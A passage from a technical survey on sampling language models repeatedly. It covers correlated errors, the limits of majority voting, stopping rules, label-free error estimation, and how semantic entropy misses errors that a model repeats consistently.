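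ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) × ρ_w

A single session can't separate the within-question term from the between-question term, because anything that lowered a question's success rate for the whole session would make the question look harder. In Bay and Yearick's five sessions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the within-question term was about 0.0007, with a 95% interval of 0.0005 to 0.0009. Combining it with the between-question term reproduced the total to within 0.001.

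Those sessions used one very small model, with fixed settings and no tools. An agent that searches the web is more exposed to disturbances shared across runs. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers, so a slow search service could make several runs of a question fail together. Their published correlations do not separate such effects from the difficulty of the question.

### An effective sample is not a vote

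Several papers put ρ into the formula for the effective number and treat the result as a number of useful votes. Nitarach calculates that at ρ = 0.3, eight attempts amount to 2.6 "effective votes". This argument motivated an unsuccessful attempt to diversify the prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine different models grading the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2. Yu and colleagues write that samples beyond the eighth add little independent evidence to the vote.

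The formula comes from the variance of an average, but a majority vote behaves differently. McCaul (2026) notes in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, a theoretical study of organisations, that extra independent inputs make an average more precise without changing its expected value, but make a small bias more decisive under majority rule. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, its expected average is still 60% after a thousand samples, but the majority is almost certain to be right.

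The effective number of samples can be misleading as a count of votes, as two invented models show. Every question has two possible answers. Model X is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the other half. Model Y is right 80% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 30% on the remaining tenth.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one sample | 75% | 75% |
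| Intraclass correlation | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Effective number for 9 samples | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Effective number for 101 samples | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Accuracy after a vote of 9 | 87% | 89% |
| Accuracy after a vote of 101 | 99% | 90% |
| Accuracy as the number of samples grows | 100% | 90% |

The two models have the same accuracy and the same correlation, so their effective number of samples is the same at every sample size, with a limit of 8.3. A vote among eight or nine independent samples, each right 75% of the time, would give the right answer roughly 93% to 95% of the time. Voting over model X's samples eventually does better than that, while voting over model Y's never reaches it.

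The same problem affects rules that use ρ to decide when to stop sampling. Yu and colleagues propose stopping when another sample would add less than 0.025 to the effective number of samples. For both model X and model Y, that happens at 43 samples. Model X's accuracy is then about 95% and still improving, while model Y had almost reached its limit after nine samples.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rule kept between 96% and 103% of the accuracy reached with 32 samples. These percentages are less impressive than they sound because voting added little accuracy. On GSM8K, single samples from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 79.2% and the majority of 32 reached 81.9%, so one sample already kept 97% of the 32-sample accuracy. The rule's six samples reached 81.6%, which is most of the available gain, but a result on GSM8K can't establish that ρ is the right guide elsewhere.

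*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the formula more carefully. It states that the design effect describes the averaging of standardised errors, and calculates majority-vote results separately.

### When shared causes put a floor under majority error

A majority can become reliable even when voters' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves a theorem about voters who share some circumstance but decide independently once it is fixed. The circumstance sets the chance that a voter is right, which is the same for every voter and never exactly one half. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a circumstance in which each voter is more likely wrong than right.

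Repeated samples from one model share one circumstance, the question. The floor under majority error is therefore the share of questions on which the model's success rate is below one half. Model X has no such questions and so no floor, and its correlation only slows the improvement from adding samples. Model Y has a floor of 10%. When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can do better than this floor because the correct answer can win without a majority.

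Aksu also derives the effective number, but only to match the variance of the vote share. The paper concludes that at a correlation of 0.1, adding one more member to a committee of a thousand gains almost nothing, because the committee is already about as good as ten independent voters. This conclusion holds for the precision of the vote share, but not for the majority's accuracy. Between nine and 101 samples, model X's effective number rises by only about three, while its error rate falls from 13% to 1%.

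Some statistical models predict a floor even when the data give no evidence of one. A beta distribution always gives some probability to success rates below one half, so a fitted beta-binomial model predicts a floor even if no question on the test has a success rate that low. Aksu shows that another standard model of correlated votes, based on the normal distribution, has a positive floor at every positive correlation. Before relying on such a prediction, a researcher should check how many questions have observed success rates below one half.

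### Repeated classifications without correct labels

The calculations so far assume that someone knows which samples are right. A company that uses a model to pick out complaints from customer messages may have no correct labels. It can have the model classify each message several times, but if the model calls a message a complaint every time, the message may be a real complaint or the model may be repeating the same mistake.

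A latent class model is one way to estimate the error rates when the correct labels are unknown. It treats the correct label as an unknown variable, and it is fitted by finding the combination of values that best explains the observed counts. In the standard version, each rating of an item is "yes" with one probability if the true answer is yes and another if it is no, and all ratings are independent given the true answer. The number of yes ratings then follows a mixture of two binomial distributions.

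The assumption fails because items with the same true answer differ in difficulty. One ordinary message may look nothing like a complaint, while the model may label another a complaint nine times out of ten. Two ratings of a randomly chosen ordinary message are therefore correlated.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* replaces each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one. Each item has its own chance of a yes rating, drawn from one beta distribution if the item is truly yes and from another if it is truly no. The model has four unknowns: the share of items that are truly yes, the false acceptance rate (how often a true no gets a yes), the false rejection rate (how often a true yes gets a no), and a correlation shared by both groups.

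The researchers compared both versions on 250 items with human labels. Each item asked whether a response to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Seven open models rated every item ten times under three prompts. The items were divided into an easier and a harder set, which made 42 settings of model, prompt and item set. The binomial version underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, typically by 0.31, because the models' ratings were often unanimous and unanimous ratings lowered its error estimates. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 90% of settings on the easier set and 57% on the harder one.

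Whether the unknowns can be recovered without labels depends on several conditions. The model must say yes more often to true yes items than to true no items. If it does the opposite, the method confuses the two groups, because swapping their names explains the data equally well. If the correlation is already known, three ratings per item are enough. If it is not, five are enough for almost every combination of values, but four can leave two different explanations with identical predictions. For example, with four ratings per item, these two sets of values produce exactly the same distribution of counts:

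| | One explanation | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Share truly yes | 50% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.71 |

If the correlation is 1, all ratings of an item are the same, and no number of repetitions can recover the error rates.

Even when these conditions are met, the estimate can be poor, especially if the correlation is high. The researchers simulated 250 items with ten ratings each and a true total error rate of 0.25. At a correlation of 0.75, the beta-binomial version underestimated the total by 0.10 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. At 0.90, it underestimated the total by 0.19. Correlations on the easier set of real items ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which puts many practical cases in the range where the estimate is poor.

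Revealing the correct labels of 10% of the real items reduced the average error in the estimated share of true yes items from 0.122 to 0.027, in the settings where the model favoured true yes items. The researchers chose the labelled items so that their mix of yes and no matched the full set, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would have with a random choice. The labels did not help the method decide which of the other items were truly yes, because a consistently misclassified message still has the same ten ratings as a correctly classified one, and labels on other messages don't reveal which is which.

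## Predicting whether a vote removes an error or keeps it

Models X and Y had the same accuracy and the same intraclass correlation, but voting raised one model's accuracy to nearly 100% and left the other's at 90%. The models differed in how often the most common answer to a question, the modal answer, was correct. A vote over many samples returns the modal answer, and that answer's lead over the second most common one determines how many samples the vote needs.

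### Why a vote converges on the modal answer

Suppose a model gives its modal answer to a question with probability *p*₁ and a rival answer with a smaller probability *p*₂. Each sample scores +1 for the modal answer, −1 for the rival and 0 for anything else. The total score is the modal answer's lead over the rival in votes, and the expected score per sample is *p*₁ − *p*₂, which is positive.

Samples for one question are independent, so by the law of large numbers the average score approaches *p*₁ − *p*₂ as the samples accumulate. From some point on it stays positive, and the modal answer stays ahead of the rival. The same argument works for every other rival, and their number is finite, so eventually the modal answer leads them all and the vote returns it. (If two answers tie exactly for first place, the vote never settles.)

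As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a single question approaches 1 if the modal answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over a whole test, accuracy approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

The proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) also covers a limited number of samples. If γ is the modal answer's lead over the runner-up and the question has *A* possible answers, a vote of *n* samples returns the modal answer with probability at least

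1 − (*A* − 1) × e^(−*n*γ²/2)

This guarantee is conservative. On Q3 in the invented table, the right answer has 40% of the samples and its nearest rivals have 20% each, so γ is 0.2 and *A* is 5. The formula requires about 220 samples for a 95% guarantee, while a normal approximation suggests about 50 are enough.

### The ceiling in the invented table

If the observed shares in the table are the model's true probabilities, we can calculate the accuracy of a vote of any size. Q1 is always right and Q5 is always wrong, so vote size affects accuracy only on the other three questions. We break ties at random.

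| Samples in the vote | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average over all five | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The ceiling is 0.60 because the most common answer is right on Q1, Q2 and Q3. The correct answer has a majority only on Q1 and Q2, so a rule requiring more than half of the samples would end at 0.40. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, approaches 0.80 because the model sometimes gets Q4 right.

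On Q4, extra samples raise coverage but lower the vote's accuracy. One sample is right 30% of the time, a vote of three is right 22% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 10% of the time. Bay and Yearick call this anti-scaling. It eventually happens on every question where the model can produce the right answer but is more likely to produce a particular wrong one.

When the most common answer is wrong, adding votes can still raise accuracy before lowering it. Suppose 35% of samples give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and the rest scatter over answers that hardly ever repeat. A single sample is right 30% of the time. A vote of nine is right about 42% of the time, because the scattered answers rarely win and the two leading answers are almost equally common. A vote of 1,000 is right only about 2% of the time. An improvement between one sample and nine therefore doesn't prove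 that the most common answer is right.

### The gap between coverage and voting in real data

Bay and Yearick measured this gap in their log of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's samples on the 500 problems of MATH-500. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88% with all 256 samples, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64. The model therefore produced a correct answer at least once on 43% of the problems where the vote returned a wrong one. Only 20% of the problems had a correct majority, so most of the vote's successes came from problems like Q3, where the correct answer won without a majority.

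The gap also appears in larger models. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, analysed public samples from Llama-3-70B on the MATH problems. Increasing the samples per problem from 16 to 1,024 raised coverage from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the vote's accuracy stayed near 60%.

Coverage shows what a system could achieve if something else, such as a test suite or a proof checker, picked out the correct sample. Without such a check, higher coverage doesn't help the user, who receives only one answer.

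### Questions that voting makes worse

Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 four-option science questions. For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote of 64 samples, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
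| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, which is possible because the gains can be larger than the losses. If a wrong answer is the most common, the right answer has less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If the right answer is the most common of four options, it may have little more than a quarter of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points.

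For example, suppose a model is right 20% of the time on each of six questions, where its most common answer is wrong, and 55% of the time on each of four others. Its average accuracy is 34%. A vote over a very large number of samples is always wrong on the six and always right on the four, so average accuracy rises to 40% even though voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions.

The headline percentages count every decline equally, even a fall from 2% to zero, which few users would notice. Llama-3-8B also started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence. Its 95% interval, 49.5% to 63.6%, just includes the possibility that voting harmed fewer than half of such questions. On the 151 questions Bahuguna reserved for testing predictions made in advance, the rate was 60.3% (interval 53.0% to 68.2%).

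Those 151 questions also show how much the average depends on the mix of questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.8% on them with one sample and with a vote of 64. Its gain from voting on the full set therefore came entirely from the other 47 questions, which were easier for it.

### Why two gates did not help

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to vote only where it helps. Bahuguna calculated that using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy over a single sample by roughly 10 to 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 to 14 points for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna then tested two rules, or gates, that made this choice without the correct answers.

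The agreement gate drew eight samples. If at least 75% agreed, it returned their answer. Otherwise, it used the vote of 64 samples. It scored 36.8% and 31.2%, almost exactly the same as always voting with 64 samples, but reduced the average number of samples to 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Llama-3-8B.

Bahuguna found that high agreement was a poor sign of a correct answer on this test but did not explain why. The gate's design suggests why it changed so little. When six or more of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer, so it rarely matters which branch the gate takes. On a question like Q4, a single sample would have been the best choice, but the gate never used one.

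The entropy gate drew four samples and averaged the model's uncertainty about each successive token. If the average was below a threshold, the gate returned the most common of the four answers; otherwise it voted over 64 samples. Its accuracy again barely differed from that of the alternatives. On the 151 reserved questions, the gate scored 31.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, the same as a single sample or a vote over 64, and 30.5% for Llama-3-8B, the same as a vote over 64.

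Bahuguna identified a measurement problem in this case. The responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the chosen option. Leaving that token out of the average changed the result only from 0.2232 to 0.2237. The gate was therefore measuring how predictable the prose was, and it barely reflected the model's certainty about its answer.

Measuring certainty at the answer itself did not solve the problem. For samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen option with that of its nearest competitor. The median odds were at least 780 million to one in favor of the chosen option. Even in these samples, the reasoning had apparently settled the choice before the model wrote the answer letter. Across questions, right answers had very high odds slightly more often than wrong ones, but among samples for the same question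 there was no detectable difference.

### The same wrong answer wins again

If a wrong answer wins because it is the model's most likely answer, it should win again when someone repeats the whole vote. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a planning task in which a model must combine disaster-response tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, into a workflow with the right steps and connections. Qwen3.5-9B wrote 34 workflows for each of 183 tasks, and the researchers then repeated the process independently.

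On 28 tasks in the first run and 33 in the second, the model produced a correct workflow at least once, but a wrong one received more votes. The two runs had 25 of these tasks in common, and on 24 of them exactly the same wrong workflow won both times.

The figure of 24 out of 25 covers only tasks that failed in both runs, which favours stable errors. Another 11 tasks met the definition in only one run. Even so, independent slips could hardly produce the same winner so often, because a workflow can go wrong in many ways. Strict matching doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers examined 60 lost votes from several experiments, 57 of the winning workflows contained real mistakes, such as the wrong tool, and the other three were correct plans with the steps in a different order.

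A wrong answer that recurs under one prompt can become rare under another. For one task, GPT-4o-mini fed the output of one image-analysis tool into a second tool that needed the original image. This incorrect workflow received 25 of 32 votes with the basic prompt. With a differently worded prompt, it received one of 32, and the correct workflow received 29. Sampling only with the basic prompt would have made the error look like a fixed limit of the model.

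### When wrong answers cannot scatter

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wisdom-of-crowds methods make models more truthful. Five open models answered each two-choice question 25 times. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. The researchers compared single samples with a majority vote and four other rules, including votes weighted by the model's stated confidence. No rule was consistently better than a single sample.

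The results for individual models are mixed. On the reading questions, a majority vote raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% and left GPT-OSS-120B's at 80%. On the expert questions, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 11.7% to 8.7%. A model that is right 12% of the time on yes-or-no questions must prefer the wrong answer on most of them, so a majority vote should lower its accuracy. On the forecasts, all accuracies stayed close to 50%.

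The tests used only 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind. The interval for GPT-OSS-20B's vote on the reading questions runs from 72% to 88%, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Some losses on the common-sense questions were much larger, such as GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 62.5% to 38.9%. With only two options, voting can lower accuracy that much only if the samples nearly all agree on most of the questions the vote gets right and split fairly evenly on most of those it gets wrong. That is possible, but unusual enough that it is worth checking whether the two figures were calculated differently.

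Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe questions with two options as the most favourable case for such methods. These questions are closer to the least favourable case for a plain vote, because every error is a vote for the same wrong answer. The right answer can then win only with a majority, and a case like Q3 can't occur.

Li and Li prove the general point. If several wrong answers to a question are merged into one, the vote's accuracy can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. In their numerical example, each sample has a 30% chance of being right, a 60% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of giving no usable answer. If all the wrong samples agree, a vote of 16 is right 7.4% of the time. If they spread evenly over 32 wrong answers, it is right 88.7% of the time. The accuracy of a single sample is 30% in both cases. (The collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for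 a question coincide, measures this kind of concentration.)

The effect also appeared in a real model. Qwen3.5-4B sorted lists of 16 words, and 16 samples voted on each list. Shuffling the input words separately for each sample raised the vote's accuracy from 57.4% to 78.5%, even though single samples were no more accurate, because it made their mistakes less alike. The equivalent change on 768 multiple-choice questions raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, so the method doesn't work on every task.

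### Where voting does help

Voting helps most when a model often gets a question wrong but rarely repeats the same wrong answer. Many arithmetic and competition mathematics questions are like this. In Bay and Yearick's data, voting raised Llama-3-8B from 77% to 87% on GSM8K and Llama-3-70B from 93% to 97%. On MATH-500, it raised the much smaller Llama model from 27% to its ceiling of 45%.

Althoubi (September 2026) reports results for eight open models. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples improved accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the four models that answered without a long reasoning phase and 1.1 points for the four that reasoned first. The reasoning models had fewer errors to remove, and the vote removed 25% of the errors in both groups. On four other tests, two in mathematics and two multiple-choice, it removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

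A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for a vote to remove. If most samples for a question are right, the vote is right however the errors are distributed. If fewer than half are right, the outcome can depend on how the wrong answers are spread, unless the model never produces the right answer. When Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on, fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 37% of questions with reasoning off and 14% with it on.

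Voting also improved the planning results, despite the recurring errors. In the first run of Qwen3.5-9B, one sample per task gave 107 correct workflows out of 183. Voting over four or more samples gave between 124 and 129, so most of the benefit of voting came from the first few samples. Coverage kept rising, to 159.

### Estimating the lead and deciding whether to continue

To predict the result of a vote, a researcher can draw a first batch of samples, count the votes for the top two answers and ask whether further samples could change their order. If the total number of samples is fixed in advance, the researcher can sometimes be certain that they couldn't. Li and Li's rule is to stop sampling once the leader is ahead by at least as many votes as there are samples left, or by at least one more than that if the runner-up would win a tie. For example, if the limit is 16 and the leader has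 eight votes to the runner-up's two after 11 samples, sampling can stop because the five remaining samples can't close a gap of six votes.

In Li and Li's tests with a limit of 16 samples, this rule saved 28% of the samples on multiple-choice questions and 30% on maths problems without changing any result. No exact rule can save more than half, because the leading answer needs about half of all the votes before its win is certain. For large votes, the expected saving is γ/(1 + γ), where γ is again the true lead as a share of the samples, so a lead of 0.4 saves about 29%.

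A vote's result can be practically settled before it is mathematically certain. On Q4, the wrong answer leads by seven to three after ten samples. With six samples left, the right answer can win outright only if it gets all six. If the model has a 30% chance of giving the right answer on each sample, that answer has a 0.07% chance of winning and a 1% chance of tying. Even if the two answers were equally likely, the right one would have only a 1.6% chance of winning and a 9.4% chance of tying.

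Without a fixed limit, the aim is to find out whether the current leader is the modal answer. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains a common stopping rule that uses only the vote counts of the top two answers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The rule starts by treating every possible split of probability between the two answers as equally likely. After the votes are counted, the leader's share of their combined probability follows a beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1. The portion of that distribution above one half is the probability that the leader is truly ahead, and sampling stops when this probability passes a threshold such as 95%.

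| Question | Votes for the top two | Probability that the leader is truly ahead | Leader is | Decision at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 and 0 | 99.95% | Right | Stop |
| Q2 | 9 and 1 | 99.4% | Right | Stop |
| Q3 | 4 and 2 | 77% | Right | Continue |
| Q4 | 7 and 3 | 89% | Wrong | Continue |
| Q5 | 10 and 0 | 99.95% | Wrong | Stop |

The figure for Q3 is too high because the calculation ignores the other answer that also has two votes. The rule works as intended on Q1 and Q5, where more samples would almost certainly change nothing. Under the rule, the researcher draws more samples on Q3 and Q4, which will probably help on Q3 and hurt on Q4. The researcher can't predict this difference from the vote counts alone.

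The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number. For two answers with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, a normal approximation gives the number for a 95% chance that the more common one is ahead:

*n* ≈ 2.7 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − γ²) / γ²

Q4, with shares of 70% and 30%, needs about 14 samples, while a split of 51% to 49% needs nearly 7,000. Bay and Yearick suggest a different guide, the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. This number is about two for the 51–49 split, so relying on it would badly underestimate the samples required.

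When the lead is too small for the available budget, the system can decline to answer. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that estimates the lead and then stops early, keeps sampling to the limit or refuses. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the rule used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight but refused 18.8% of the questions. On MATH it refused about half, and 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct. The version tested has no proven error rate. A stricter version does, but its guarantee covers only finding the most common answer, which can be wrong. Neither version would refuse Q5, where every vote goes to the same wrong answer.

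Predicting whether a settled vote is right requires known answers to a sample of questions like those the system will face. The share of these questions on which the model's most common answer is right estimates the ceiling on voting accuracy. If the ceiling is well above single-sample accuracy, voting is worth the extra samples. If coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, is well above the ceiling, a separate check on the answers could improve accuracy more than extra votes.

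Such a check can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the tool specifications and let it choose among the three workflows with the most votes. Over nine sets of results, it corrected 90 wrong decisions and overturned 175 right ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting corrections and newly introduced errors separately, because a small net gain in accuracy can hide many new errors.

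## Detecting errors from disagreement when there is no answer key

A user who asks a model a new question usually has no answer key, but can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. If the question has only one correct answer, conflicting samples can't all be right. Several error detectors rely on this, and they catch many random errors but miss an error that the model repeats every time.

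### Calculating semantic entropy

The best-known detector is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over distinct meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, described three stages, the last of which has two parts:

1. Draw several answers to the question from one model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
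3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get a probability *p* for each meaning, then calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning. If there are *m* equally likely meanings, it is ln *m*, which is 0.69 for two and 2.30 for ten. (Some software uses logarithms to base 2, which makes every value 1.44 times as large.)

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33, so most of the original entropy came from differences in wording.

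One way to get the probabilities is from the model's own token probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of a complete answer, but this product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead. They then rescale the group totals to add up to 1. The other way uses only the share of samples in each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues called this the discrete version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that the two versions performed about equally well on other models.

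Published formulas for the first version also differ. The estimator in the 2023 paper averages −ln *p* over the groups with equal weight, while the one in the 2024 paper weights each group by its probability. For the Paris example, the first formula gives 1.20 and the second gives 0.33, so researchers should check which formula produced the scores before comparing them.

The discrete version tends to be too low with few samples, because rare answers may not appear. Ten identical answers give a score of zero, but they are compatible with a 26% chance of a different answer. If only one other answer were possible, with that probability, the true entropy would be 0.57.

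### Semantic entropy on the invented table

The discrete version needs only the shares of the different answers, so it is easy to calculate for the five invented questions.

| Question | Shares of the answers | Semantic entropy | Agreement rate | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% | Right |
| Q2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 90% | Right |
| Q3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.47 | 40% | Right |
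| Q4 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 | 70% | Wrong |
| Q5 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% | Wrong |

Q3 has the highest score, but voting gives the right answer to it. Q1 and Q5 have the same score, even though the model always gets Q1 right and Q5 wrong.

How well the score works depends on which answer it is used to judge. If the system returns the result of a vote, the AUROC on these five questions is 0.42, slightly worse than chance. (Of the six possible pairs of a wrong vote and a right one, the wrong vote has the higher entropy in two and ties in one.) If the system returns one random sample, the AUROC is 0.56, because six of the ten samples for Q3 are wrong and its high score is a useful warning. Published tests differ in which answer is judged. Farquhar and colleagues used a separate answer drawn at a temperature of 0.1, Tan and colleagues used the greedy answer, and other researchers use the majority answer.

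Entropy is also a poor guide to how secure a vote is. Suppose the samples for one question split evenly between two answers, while for another question half the samples give one answer and five other answers get a tenth each. The agreement rate is 50% in both cases. The entropy is 0.69 for the first question and 1.50 for the second, yet the second vote is much more secure because its leading answer is 40 percentage points ahead.

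### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT-30B, a Meta model that is now long out of date, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, the samples had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the useful information was in whether the answers differed at all. The best temperature was 0.5. Lower temperatures produced too little variety to reveal uncertainty, and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

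Farquhar and colleagues extended the tests to six models and five sets of questions, including biomedical questions and maths word problems. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations was 0.79. Entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations both scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

They limited their claims to confabulations, which they defined as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because of false training data or faulty reasoning. They argued that the method's success on all errors, including those it was not designed for, suggested that confabulations were a major part of the total. This was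 a reasonable inference for those models, which had to answer without reference passages, but the proportion could differ for other models and questions.

The grouping can cause false alarms, as it did with the answers about Canberra. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated this variation as uncertainty.

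Long texts need an extra step because two accurate biographies can mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers then computed the entropy of the three answers and the original claim for each question. The average entropy across a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

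*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) instead draws several passages for the same prompt and scores each sentence in the original passage by how well the others support it. According to the survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the comparison can use sentence similarity, questions about the text, short word sequences, an entailment model or a prompt to a language model. The prompt worked best on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, but needed a lot of computation. Like semantic entropy, the method can't detect a false statement that appears in every passage.

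### Errors that every sample repeats

To measure how much this limitation matters, Tan and colleagues compared self-consistent errors, which appear in the greedy answer and all 15 samples, with all other errors, which they called inconsistent. In one self-consistent error, a model named aluminium instead of magnesium as the lightest widely used structural metal. In another, it answered "new moon" instead of "full moon" when asked which moon appears when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun. Tan and colleagues found the aluminium claim on several websites, so the model may have learned it from its training data, but they could not confirm this.

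They tested several detectors on each type of error separately. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on a different set of questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
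| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Semantic entropy was better at detecting inconsistent errors than the other two methods that needed no training, but it was the worst of all five methods at detecting self-consistent errors.

The score of 0.46 follows partly from how Tan and colleagues built the test. They made two subsets with equal numbers of errors, one containing only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, and added the same number of correct answers to each. If 16 answers from a model agree, ten samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too, so the entropy of a self-consistent error is zero or close to it. If every self-consistent error scored exactly zero, none could score higher than a correct answer, because entropy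 is never negative. The AUROC would then be half the share of correct answers that also scored zero, which is at most 0.5 and would be 0.46 if 92% of the correct answers were unanimous.

Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The values slightly above 0.5 mean that some of these errors must have had semantic entropy above zero. The lower values mean that correct answers often varied more than the self-consistent errors. The drops for the other detectors are more informative because none of those detectors measures disagreement between samples. Repeated errors apparently also look more like correct answers in the model's token probabilities and internal activations.

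The score of 0.88, on the other hand, overstates how well semantic entropy would work in practice, because that subset leaves out the errors the method can't detect. A realistic test contains both types of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones, which made up 21% of all errors. Weighting the two scores by each type's share of the errors gives about 0.84, close to the 0.83 that Kuhn and colleagues reported for a different model on the same kind of questions. A detector can therefore have an overall AUROC that high and still do no better than chance on a fifth of the errors.

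Tan and colleagues trained a second probe on the activations of another model as it processed the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on the self-consistent errors in SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87, which makes sense if different models tend to repeat different errors. The probes need questions with known answers for training. When they were trained on one set of questions and tested on another, adding the second model's probe raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83.

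### How the mix changes with model size

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but the two types do not fall at the same rate. Tan and colleagues counted both in nine models on TriviaQA:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
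| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
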